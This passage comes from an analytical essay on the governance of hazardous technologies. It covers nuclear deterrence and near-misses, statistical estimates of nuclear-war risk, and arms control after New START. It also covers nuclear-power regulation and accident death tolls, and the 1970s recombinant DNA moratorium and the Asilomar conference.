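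The bargain is under strain. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that diplomats from 130 states met for four weeks and, for the third conference in a row, failed to agree on a final document. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. A country deciding whether to admit inspectors will notice that inspections did not protect Iran's facilities, and that Iran had no nuclear weapon when it was attacked.

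### Deterrence and governance

Deterrence is the usual explanation for why nobody has used the bomb. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had missiles in submarines and hardened silos that could survive a surprise attack, so whoever struck first could expect annihilation in return. This fits the history of the United States and the Soviet Union, which were enemies for four decades but never went to war with each other. It fits some smaller conflicts less well. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles. SIPRI notes that both sides then took steps to avoid escalation, as deterrence predicts, but Pakistan's nuclear weapons had not prevented the attack.

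The United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan also fought long, unsuccessful wars against opponents without nuclear weapons, and neither used its own. Fear of retaliation can explain only part of this restraint. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of it to a taboo, a shared sense that using nuclear weapons is wrong. And if a small arsenal makes a country safe, it is puzzling that so few countries have built one.

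Governance better explains why so few states have nuclear weapons. The NPT helped, as did US promises to defend Germany, Japan and South Korea, which gave them less reason to want their own bombs. In the 1970s the United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop working towards a bomb. Physics made the spread of nuclear weapons easier to control. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that few states could enrich uranium or extract plutonium on an industrial scale, and that other governments can fairly easily notice reactors, centrifuges and scientists crossing borders. But treaties don't deserve credit for every country without a bomb. Forecasters in the 1960s tended to count the countries that could build one, and many of those never wanted to.

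Governance also addresses the risk of nuclear war by mistake, which deterrence makes worse. A leader who wrongly believes that enemy missiles are in the air may launch in retaliation, and the more ready his forces are to retaliate, the less time he has to discover the mistake. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972 they agreed on rules to keep their warships from provoking each other. Every state benefits when its enemy's weapons cannot be used without authorization, and according to Klyman and Piliero, the United States even shared the technology of permissive action links, locks that make a weapon unusable without a code.

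### Two near-misses

Those who credit luck point to cases in which these protections nearly failed. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The American government had told the Soviet government about this signal, but the crew apparently never heard of it. They had lost contact with Moscow, the batteries were nearly flat, and parts of the submarine were hotter than 45°C. The Americans did not know that B-59 carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead.

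Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on the submarine B-59, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, happened to be aboard. He helped to calm Savitsky, and the submarine surfaced.

According to Orlov, Captain Savitsky was furious but controlled himself after talking to Arkhipov and the political officer. The popular version is simpler: three officers voted and Arkhipov alone refused. Some other officers from the mission doubted that Savitsky had given the order. Arkhipov himself placed the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when low-flying American aircraft made the captain think he was under attack. The Soviet captains also disagreed about whether they could fire a nuclear torpedo without permission from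 Moscow. Nobody knows whether Kennedy would have answered with nuclear weapons if B-59 had fired.

The second case was a false alarm. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, monitoring a new satellite system for detecting American missile launches. It reported one launch and then four more. Relations with the United States were very bad, and less than four weeks earlier the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm. He thought the Americans were unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Ground radar showed nothing, but it could not have detected missiles that early. He later said that he had been about 50% sure. The satellites had registered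 sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

Petrov could not launch anything himself. If he had reported the alarm as a real attack, the warning would have gone to the general staff and the political leadership, who could have waited for the radars, which would have shown no missiles. People who think the incident came very close to nuclear war answer that Soviet leaders greatly feared a surprise attack and would have had only minutes to decide, with a trained officer telling them one had begun.

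Both men behaved well, but it is unclear how much depended on them, and this matters a great deal for the argument from luck. Suppose there have been ten such incidents. If each had a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was 35%, and the world was lucky. If each had a 1% chance, the chance of avoiding war was 90%, and several layers of protection were working roughly as intended. A long list of near-misses is alarming either way, but it cannot show which probability is right.

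Deterrence, governance and luck partly explain different things. Deterrence is the best explanation of why leaders did not start a nuclear war on purpose, and there is a good case that governance did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Luck is most plausible as an explanation of why accidents and false alarms did not end in disaster, since leaders' good intentions were not enough to prevent it.

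### What eighty years of survival can show

Another way to estimate the danger is from the absence of nuclear war since 1945. If the risk is the same every year, the probability of getting through 80 years without a nuclear war is 1 minus the annual risk, raised to the 80th power. At a risk of 1% a year, this is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%.

The last column of the table shows how the record should change the beliefs of someone who at first finds the four levels of risk equally likely. Each level becomes more or less likely depending on how well it predicted what happened.

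| Annual risk of nuclear war | Probability of 80 years without one | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 25% | 63% |
| 1% | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| 3% | 9% | 25% | 6% |
| 5% | 2% | 25% | 1% |

The record is strong evidence against a risk of 5% a year and fairly strong evidence against 3%. It hardly counts against 1%, since a world with that risk would get through 80 years without nuclear war almost half the time. Yet 1% a year is a very high risk, because if it continued, there would be a 55% chance of nuclear war in the next 80 years. The person in the table starts with an average estimate of about 2.3% a year and ends with 0.6%.

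The risk has varied over the period. It was higher in October 1962, for example, than in most of the 1990s. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If he was right, the probability of surviving the whole period was at most 67%, however safe the other years were. The calculation therefore estimates the average risk over the period, and it applies to the future only if the future resembles the past.

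A subtler objection concerns survivorship. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to estimate the risk. Anyone who looks back will therefore find no such war, whether the risk was high or low, so its absence seems to be no evidence of how high the risk was.

This objection has some force against estimates of human extinction, but much less against estimates of nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. Billions of people would be alive to notice if a bomb had destroyed a single city or if India and Pakistan had fought a nuclear war, and neither has happened. Even for a much worse war, allowing for the objection changes the numbers only a little. If the risk of a war that kills half of all people were 1% a year, the chance of 80 years of peace would be 45%, and 62% of the people alive afterwards, counted across all possible outcomes, would look back on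 peace. At a risk of 5% a year, the corresponding figures are 2% and 3%. The record is still strong evidence for the lower risk.

The philosopher John Leslie gave a reason to doubt the objection even where it seems strongest. In his example, a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but he could still reasonably suspect that they missed on purpose.

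### Estimates of the risk to 2045

The largest survey of expert opinion on the question is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, by Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The typical participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires. The median answer was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the American public.

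Spread over about twenty years, these come to roughly 0.25%, 0.05% and 0.5% a year. Eighty years without such a catastrophe would have a probability of 82% at the experts' rate and 96% at the superforecasters', so the record can't show which of these two groups is right. Earlier surveys covered different events, and some produced much higher estimates. In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists how likely a nuclear attack was anywhere in the world in the next ten years, and their median estimate was 20%. No attack occurred, but even if that estimate was right, there was an 80% chance of none.

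Participants who gave high estimates cited wars involving nuclear powers, proliferation and the weakening of arms control. Those who gave low estimates cited deterrence, better safety mechanisms and leaders who mostly act rationally. The median participant thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25% and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk.

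The experts also thought that six feasible policy measures would together halve the risk, by their median estimate. They expected the largest reduction, 25%, from a secure network for leaders to talk during a crisis, followed by 20% from reviews in which each nuclear state looks for ways its weapons could go off by mistake. But they gave each of these only a 15% chance of happening. The Managing the Atom Project's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), a summary of the same research, adds that respondents thought less of two widely discussed ideas: a promise never to use nuclear weapons first and an end to the American president's sole authority to launch them.

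These are opinions, mostly from people in the United States and Western Europe, with few from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Still, they are far from Snow's certainty. A person who expects a 5% risk that policy could halve believes neither that catastrophe is the default nor that things will be fine if left alone.

### Arms control after New START

New START, one of the protections those experts had in mind, expired in February 2026. The treaty, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. This limit counted every warhead on deployed long-range missiles but only one for each heavy bomber, however many weapons it could carry. The treaty was already weak when it expired, because inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Its end left the two countries without any agreed limit on strategic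 nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a new deal.

Six months passed without one. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by its director, Daryl Kimball, blames President Trump, who had turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to the main limits while they negotiated. The American government wants a treaty that includes China. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". As Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and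 announced no negotiations on cuts. Kimball points out that the three countries have held a formal dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, with no tangible results.

China's reluctance is understandable. It has about 620 warheads, while AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) gives more than 5,000 each for Russia and the United States. Equal limits at today's American level would let China build thousands more, and limits that froze the present ratio would keep its arsenal permanently smaller. But China is also expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, and some Americans want to deploy more warheads in response.

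SIPRI estimates that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert on ballistic missiles. The total has fallen almost every year since the Cold War, because Russia and the United States dismantled old warheads faster than anyone deployed new ones. SIPRI expects the total to start rising again in the coming years.

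## Nuclear power: from promotion to restriction and back

Nuclear reactors use the same chain reaction as the bomb, but in the 1950s governments expected them to bring cheap electricity to rich and poor countries alike, and changed the law to get them built sooner. By the late 1980s many voters in Western democracies expected reactors to cause a disaster, and few of their governments were still ordering new ones. The accidents that frightened these voters killed far fewer people than coal smoke does in an ordinary year, so people often cite nuclear power as a case where excessive caution caused the harm. The mortality figures support this view well, but the evidence on building costs and on weapons is much more mixed.

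### Promotion and the liability cap

The hopeful view took its name from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. He proposed that countries with fissile material give some of it to an international agency for use in power stations, medicine and farming. The agency opened in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but it came to inspect nuclear material far more than distribute it. Meanwhile, the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of friendly countries, although its own consultants had warned in 1946 that civilian nuclear work overlapped with bomb-making.

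In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors. That September Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". It is unclear whether he meant ordinary reactors or fusion, which nobody had yet made to work. The engineers designing power stations did not expect electricity to be that cheap, but the slogan suited the commission, which had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it.

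Electricity companies held back from building reactors because insurers, even after pooling their resources, would cover at most $60 million per reactor. In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident at a reactor 30 miles from a large city might kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage to property. Congress responded that year by passing the Price–Anderson Act, which required operators to buy the $60 million of private cover, added $500 million from the government, and capped liability at the total. That $560 million would have paid for 8% of the property damage in the Brookhaven scenario.

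Supporters of the Price-Anderson Act argued that a bad accident was extremely unlikely and that insurers stayed away only because they had no accident record to base prices on. They may have been right, but the case still fits poorly with the belief that nuclear power would bring benefits by default. Under ordinary liability law, most companies would have stayed out, and the United States would probably have had very few private reactors. Congress passed the Act in 1957 for ten years but has kept renewing it. Reactor operators now share the cost of a large accident, up to a cap of about $16 billion.

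### How the radiation rules work

By the early 1970s many Americans doubted that one agency could both promote and regulate an industry. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's radiation rules combined a scientific model with a principle for applying it, and both put the burden of proof on operators.

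The model is the linear no-threshold model, or LNT. High doses of radiation clearly cause cancer, as studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed. LNT extends the relationship in a straight line down to zero, so that half the dose carries half the risk and no dose is completely safe. Scientists measure doses in sieverts, and an American receives about 3 thousandths of a sievert (3 millisieverts) a year from natural sources. A common estimate is that one sievert adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. For a whole population, this gives

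expected extra deaths = 0.05 × (number of people) × (average dose in sieverts).

If an accident exposed a million people to 1 millisievert each, the formula would give 0.05 × 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 50 deaths. About 200,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone could change that number by several hundred, so no study could confirm or rule out the 50 extra deaths. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, says that cause and coincidence become hard to separate below a few hundred millirems (a few millisieverts).

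Devanney, in *Trump's NRC Executive Order*, calls LNT "biological nonsense" because cells repair damage to their DNA, and thinks it overstates the harm from a reactor accident by many orders of magnitude. But this repair is imperfect. INWORKS, a study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, found in 2023 that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose even among workers whose total exposure was fairly low. This is evidence against a high threshold, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a 1 millisievert dose.

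Operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. In the United States the legal limit is 50 millisieverts a year for workers and 1 for the public, but operators below these limits must still reduce doses until the next reduction would cost more than it is worth. In the 1990s the NRC valued a reduction of 0.01 sievert to one person at $2,000. Under LNT, 20 sieverts spread over any number of people cause one expected death, so the NRC was in effect willing to make operators spend $4 million to prevent one, which is a normal price for safety. But if LNT overstates the harm of small doses tenfold, the real price was $40 million per life, and the same money would have saved more people almost anywhere else.

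### Three accidents

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted. The containment building around the reactor held in nearly all the radioactive material, and nobody has linked any death to the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then demanded changes to control rooms, training and equipment, including at plants already under construction. The industry's decline had already begun before the accident. Demand for electricity had slowed after the oil crisis of 1973 and interest rates had risen, and American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and 1978.

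Chernobyl was far worse. On 26 April 1986, explosions during a safety test at the plant in Soviet Ukraine destroyed a reactor that had serious design flaws and no full containment building. The core burned in the open air and released radioactive material for about nine days. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) cites a United Nations committee that conclusively attributed 43 deaths to radiation by 2006: 28 plant staff and emergency workers, and 15 people with thyroid cancer. Estimates that apply the linear no-threshold (LNT) model to everyone exposed are much higher, from about 4,000 eventual deaths in the most affected groups to about 16,000 across Europe.

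Chernobyl did much harm besides the deaths it caused. Carnegie Endowment (2026) researchers estimate that clean-up and compensation cost nearly a trillion dollars, and large areas are still uninhabitable. *The Long-Run Consequences of Chernobyl* compared Ukrainians by the level of fallout where they lived in 1986 and found large psychological effects 20 years later. The accident also affected politics in other countries. In Finland, the share of people with a positive view of nuclear power fell from 35% to 22%. In *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents*, Mehic (2023) matched Swedish election results with measurements of radioactive caesium in the ground and found that voters in high-fallout areas were more likely to choose the Greens, even after accounting for their earlier views on nuclear power.

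In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation and an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. The evacuation therefore seems to have killed many more people than the radiation, although without it more people would have received higher doses. Japan was also fortunate that the wind carried most of the radioactive material out to sea.

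### Deaths per unit of electricity

Coal and gas kill people mainly through air pollution, even when no accident occurs. Kharecha and Hansen took their death rates from an earlier European study that covered the whole process, from mining the fuel to disposing of the waste. The table's last column multiplies each rate by the roughly 66,000 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity that the world's reactors produced between 1971 and 2009.

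| Source | Deaths per TWh | Range | Deaths for 66,000 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 28.67 | 7.15–114 | 1.9 million |
| Natural gas | 2.82 | 0.7–11.2 | 187,000 |
| Nuclear | 0.074 | not given | 4,900 |

By these estimates, nuclear power is nearly 400 times safer than coal and nearly 40 times safer than gas. The nuclear death rate is calculated with the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which treats even small doses of radiation as harmful, so people who doubt that model would put the rate lower. To be as deadly as gas, nuclear power would have had to cause about 180,000 more deaths in those four decades, more than ten times the high estimate for Chernobyl.

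Kharecha and Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented 1.84 million deaths. They assumed that coal plants would have replaced every reactor that ran at more than 65% of its capacity and that gas plants would have replaced the rest, which makes the replacement power 95% coal. The estimate depends heavily on that share, since the same death rates give about 180,000 deaths prevented if gas replaces all the nuclear power.

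Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues criticised the study for treating nuclear power as the only real alternative to fossil fuels and for choosing the worst figures for coal. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) denied both charges in their published *Response to comment* and said they had reported averages with full ranges. The assumption that nuclear power was the only real alternative seems reasonable for the past, because wind and solar power supplied almost nothing before 2000. It is weaker for the future, which is why they describe their projections to 2050 as upper limits.

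### Germany, Japan and the slowdown after Chernobyl

Economists had a better test when governments turned away from nuclear power after an accident, because they could observe what replaced it. Germany had planned a phase-out since 2000, and Angela Merkel's government had just postponed it when the Fukushima accident happened. Within months, the government permanently closed eight of the country's 17 reactors, and by the end of 2017 it had closed ten.

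In the working paper *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from German power stations to predict what each would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. The phase-out removed about 53 TWh of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 TWh of that, imports 10.2 TWh and gas 8.3 TWh. They estimated that the extra pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year and put the total cost at $12 billion a year. When they checked their results against air-quality monitors near the power stations, the estimated damage from deaths was only half as large. They lowered the total cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year in the version published later, so the earlier death count may also be too high.

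They concluded that policymakers would have to overestimate the risk or cost of an accident considerably to think the phase-out worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this. They cite an estimate that Fukushima will cost $330 billion to $750 billion. Closing ten reactors costs €3 billion a year, at the lowest figure. For the closures to break even by preventing a $750 billion accident, the chance of that accident must be at least 0.4% a year, treating euros and dollars as equal. The world's reactors have had two accidents on this scale in about 20,000 reactor-years, which is 0.1% a year for ten reactors. Even on these assumptions, which favour the phase-out, German reactors would have needed to be four times as dangerous as the world average.

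Japan had stopped all its reactors by May 2012. Two ran again from July 2012 to September 2013, and the first restart under new safety rules came in August 2015. Power companies replaced nuclear power with imported fuel, and electricity prices rose by up to 38%, generally most in the regions that had relied most on reactors. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) used these regional differences to study the 21 largest cities between 2007 and 2014. They found that people used less electricity when it cost more, particularly in winter, and that very cold months became deadlier. They estimate at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014, or more than 4,500 if the rest of the country responded as the large cities did.

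They compare these deaths with those the accident caused, but stopping the other reactors could not undo that accident. The deaths should instead be compared with those from accidents that the halt might have prevented. Even if the halt had prevented a certain repeat of Fukushima, with about 1,360 deaths from radiation and evacuation, it would have prevented fewer deaths than the higher prices caused. Only a much worse accident would change the result. The estimate also leaves out deaths from the pollution that the extra coal, oil and gas produced.

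Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) give by far the largest estimate of the harm from caution, in a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*. They compared the growth in the number of reactors before and after Chernobyl in 34 countries and found that each country added on average 0.301 fewer a year afterwards. Over 38 years, this adds up to 389 fewer reactors (0.301 × 34 × 38), more than the 363 that existed in 1985. They used satellite measurements of air quality near new plants to estimate that each plant saves about 816,000 years of life, and put the worldwide loss at 318 million years.

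They warn that this number "should not be interpreted literally", and there are two other reasons for caution. Reactors take many years to build, so the sharp fall in openings right after 1986 must mostly reflect orders that utilities cancelled or never placed in the 1970s. The calculation also multiplies the number of reactors by the benefit of a whole plant, though many plants have two or more reactors.

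Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies voted against nuclear power more often, mainly in close votes. British MPs sponsored by miners' unions began to make more speeches against it, while MPs sponsored by other unions did not. These are correlations, and donors may have picked politicians who were already changing their minds. But they suggest that nuclear power's competitors encouraged some of what looks like public caution. Makarin and colleagues also found that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement because they had built so few new ones, and older reactors have more accidents. Restrictions that people supported for safety may therefore have made the remaining reactors less safe.

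### What caution cost and what it prevented

The argument against caution also depends on the claim that safety rules made reactors so expensive. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared 349 reactors in seven countries in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). In the United States, costs fell at first and then rose steeply, especially for reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Costs rose more slowly in France and fell in South Korea, where the same companies repeatedly built standard designs. Regulators in all these countries used the linear no-threshold model (LNT) and some version of the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle (ALARA), so these two rules cannot explain the American increase by themselves.

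*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks American construction costs down by component. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. At recent building sites, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry's standard estimates assume.

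Regulation is partly to blame, because some of the supervisors are there to produce the paperwork that regulators demand. Regulators also kept changing requirements during construction, whereas builders could have planned for strict rules set in advance. Makarin and colleagues report that the cost of two reactors in Georgia rose from an estimated $14 billion to $23 billion, while recent Chinese reactors took four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion each. Some of this gap comes from China's cheaper labour and its experience of building reactors continuously, while the United States had lost most of its expertise.

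The benefits of regulation are harder to measure, but comparing the accidents helps. At Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, operators lost control of the reactor and its core was destroyed. Only Three Mile Island had a containment building, which American regulators required. This explains much of the difference in deaths, with none known from Three Mile Island and thousands projected from Chernobyl. At Fukushima, the regulator had been too weak. In 2012, a commission of the Japanese parliament called the accident man-made because the company had put off improving its tsunami defences and the regulator had let it. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake but stood on higher ground, shut down safely.

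The low death rate in the table is therefore the record of a heavily regulated industry. It shows that regulated nuclear power was much safer than the fossil fuels that usually replaced it, but not how reactors would have turned out without special rules. Critics of caution have their strongest case against the closure of working reactors in Germany and Japan. They have a reasonable case against the more expensive uses of ALARA, which affects small routine doses and did little to prevent meltdowns, but a poor one against containment buildings and independent inspectors.

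### Civilian reactors and the bomb

No reactor accident came near the millions of deaths that make a risk catastrophic. If nuclear power carries such a risk, it is because it helps countries build bombs. Kharecha and Hansen left this out of their calculation because they could not quantify it. If civilian programmes made a nuclear war that kills ten million people about 18 percentage points more likely over those four decades, the expected deaths would cancel out the 1.84 million lives saved. If gas rather than coal would have replaced the reactors, fewer lives were saved, and an increase of less than 2 points would be enough.

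India and Pakistan both used civilian nuclear technology to develop nuclear weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The reactor used heavy water from the United States. Pakistan used centrifuge designs from Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations. The engineer A. Q. Khan had brought the designs home after working for one of Urenco's Dutch contractors.

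Political scientists disagree about whether such cases are typical. Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Atomic Assistance* (2012), studied agreements to share civilian nuclear technology since the 1950s. He found that countries that received this help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they faced military threats. He argues that help with reactors gives a country equipment and trained people, which makes a bomb cheaper and so more tempting. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or obtain the bomb. He accepts that the programmes make a bomb technically easier to build, but thinks they also attract foreign attention and leave a country with more to lose from sanctions, because it depends on imported fuel and parts.

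The two findings are more compatible than they look because they cover different kinds of assistance. Fuhrmann counts research reactors and training, which Atoms for Peace spread widely, while Miller counts power stations, which came later and mostly under Non-Proliferation Treaty inspections. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so either result could change if researchers reclassified a few cases. On this evidence, the research reactors, fuel and training that the United States exported in the 1950s look riskier than the power stations people protested against in the 1970s.

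### The American reforms of 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders meant to quadruple American nuclear power, partly to supply data centres. One of them, the White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (*Executive Order 14300*, 2025), contrasts the 133 completed reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the few it has authorised since. Trump blamed the NRC, although reactor orders began to collapse before it had done very much. The NRC must now decide within 18 months whether a new reactor may be built and operated, and within a year whether an existing one may keep running. It must also cut staff, which will make it harder to review applications properly and still meet the deadlines.

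The order also directly criticized the radiation rules, stating that models with no safe threshold "lack sound scientific basis". In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA, which the Energy Department had already stopped using. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) reported that the dose limits would stay the same and that operators would have to take stricter precautions as workers' doses approached them. By late August the NRC was preparing to abandon the principle, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026). The NRC had said in July that it expected to finish the new rules within months.

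Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, defends the change as "removing the ambiguity". The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes it, concedes in *Will Politics Put More People’s Health at Risk from Radiation Exposure?* that the law never defines "reasonably achievable" and that the regulated institutions often interpret it for themselves. The group still considers LNT and ALARA the best methods available. The AI Now Institute adds in *Reinstate Requirements That Nuclear Energy Permitting Meet Global Standards for Nuclear Regulation* that LNT has broad international support.

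The proposal shifts the burden of proof. Under ALARA an operator must be able to show why it cannot reasonably reduce a dose further, whereas under limits alone a dose is acceptable until it nears the maximum. How much this matters depends on whether doses rise. American nuclear workers now typically receive a small fraction of their limit, and the NRC expects industry practice to keep doses low. If it did not, the limit alone would offer weak protection. A worker who received 50 millisieverts every year for 30 years would accumulate 1.5 sieverts, which under LNT adds about 7.5 percentage points to the risk of fatal cancer. Even someone who believes in a threshold should hesitate to rely on the limit alone, because this worker would reach 100 millisieverts, the threshold that Kharecha and Hansen mention, after two years. A dose spread over years may do less harm than the same dose received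 at once, but nobody knows how much less.

The savings may also be modest. Nieh does not expect major changes at existing plants, and thinks the main gain will be clearer requirements for companies designing small new reactors. If Eash-Gates and colleagues are right about what makes reactors expensive to build, faster licensing and looser dose rules will leave much of that cost unchanged.

Some supporters of nuclear power worry more about the regulator's independence. In *When Power Becomes a Liability*, Lovering describes how Trump fired Chris Hanson, an NRC commissioner and former chair, without cause a few weeks after signing the orders. She also cites a report that a government staff member working on the new rules told people to assume the NRC would do as instructed. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants more reactors, has asked for changes that follow the best available science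 and keep the public's trust (Greenwald, 2026, *Reconsidering US Radiation Protection Framework Under Executive Order 14300*). The industry has good reason to care about trust, since Germany closed eight reactors because of the Fukushima accident in Japan.

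## Recombinant DNA: a moratorium that was relaxed

Biologists working with recombinant DNA revised their rules much faster than American nuclear regulators, who took about fifty years to propose dropping the ALARA rule on radiation doses. The biologists halted some of their own experiments in 1974, agreed on strict conditions for resuming them in 1975, and had lifted most of the restrictions by about 1982. The scientists who called for the halt were unsure whether the work would end in disaster by default, and wanted to find out before anyone went further.

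### The fears of 1974

Recombinant DNA combines pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make it with restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular sequences. The enzyme EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends that attach to any other DNA it has cut. A biologist could use it to insert a toad gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry. A bacterium that received the plasmid would then copy the toad gene every time it divided. Biologists usually chose E. coli, which grows quickly in the laboratory. It also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease.

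Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces much of the alarm to an experiment that never took place. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his student Janet Mertz was interested in growing the combined DNA in E. coli. When Mertz described the plan at a course in June 1971, Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object, fearing that bacteria carrying tumour genes might settle in people's guts. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he postponed the work with E. coli.

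Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the data available at the time showed no change in their cancer rates. But this evidence was about the virus itself, and nobody knew what a gut bacterium carrying its genes would do.

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer used a plasmid to put antibiotic-resistance genes into E. coli, and other laboratories began asking for plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, an account from the period, some wanted them for the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published an open letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids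 or other DNA that copies itself.

The eleven signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt would delay worthwhile research. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year, so scientists knew roughly when the halt would be reconsidered.

### Asilomar and the matching of containment to risk

About 150 molecular biologists from 13 countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed Berg's letter but now wanted to end the moratorium without detailed restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked the panel that had drafted the strictest proposals which of its members had handled germs that could cause an epidemic.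 Its members admitted they had too little experience. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, asked whether anyone believed the work carried no hazard.

Brenner also promoted biological containment, which meant altering the bacteria and plasmids so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. Until then the discussion had mostly concerned physical containment, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air. Biological containment did the most to end the deadlock, because it offered a way to resume research without relying entirely on technicians never making mistakes.

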